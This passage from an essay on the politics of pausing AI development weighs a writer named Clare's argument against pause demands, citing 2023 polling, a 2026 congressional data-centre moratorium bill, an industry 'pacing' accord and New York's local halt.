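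Some polling at the time supported his political claim. Rethink Priorities, a research group, estimated in 2023 that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. When it asked whether an agency like the one for medicines should regulate AI, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Regulation was more popular, but about twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it.

Some of Clare's readers disagreed with his interpretation of history because campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops opposed those technologies openly and often won. Others thought that extreme demands help moderates. In Britain, Extinction Rebellion demanded net zero emissions by 2025, which may have made a 2050 target look sensible.

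The second argument was tested in the United States in 2026, when Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building of data centres. Leicht reports in *Press Play To Continue* that moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the idea within hours, with terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Nobody proposed a gentler version. Leicht expected other politicians to condemn the moratorium because doing so was an easy way to show that they weren't against technology. He also thought that any pause that did pass would leave out the difficult parts, above all an international treaty.

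Later events in Washington mostly support Clare. People in the industry united behind the word "pacing", and many stressed that they didn't want a pause. The accord included outside evaluation, which is close to the first item on his list, but no limit on speed. But the softer approach hasn't achieved much either. Trump rejected pacing as firmly as he might have rejected a pause, and the companies promised audits that no law requires. Even in California, safety requirements became law only after their sponsor weakened them.

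New York's was the only American halt to become policy. This counts against Clare's title, since a pause was good politics in at least one state. But the campaign succeeded by talking about things that people living near a data centre already cared about, which supports his advice.
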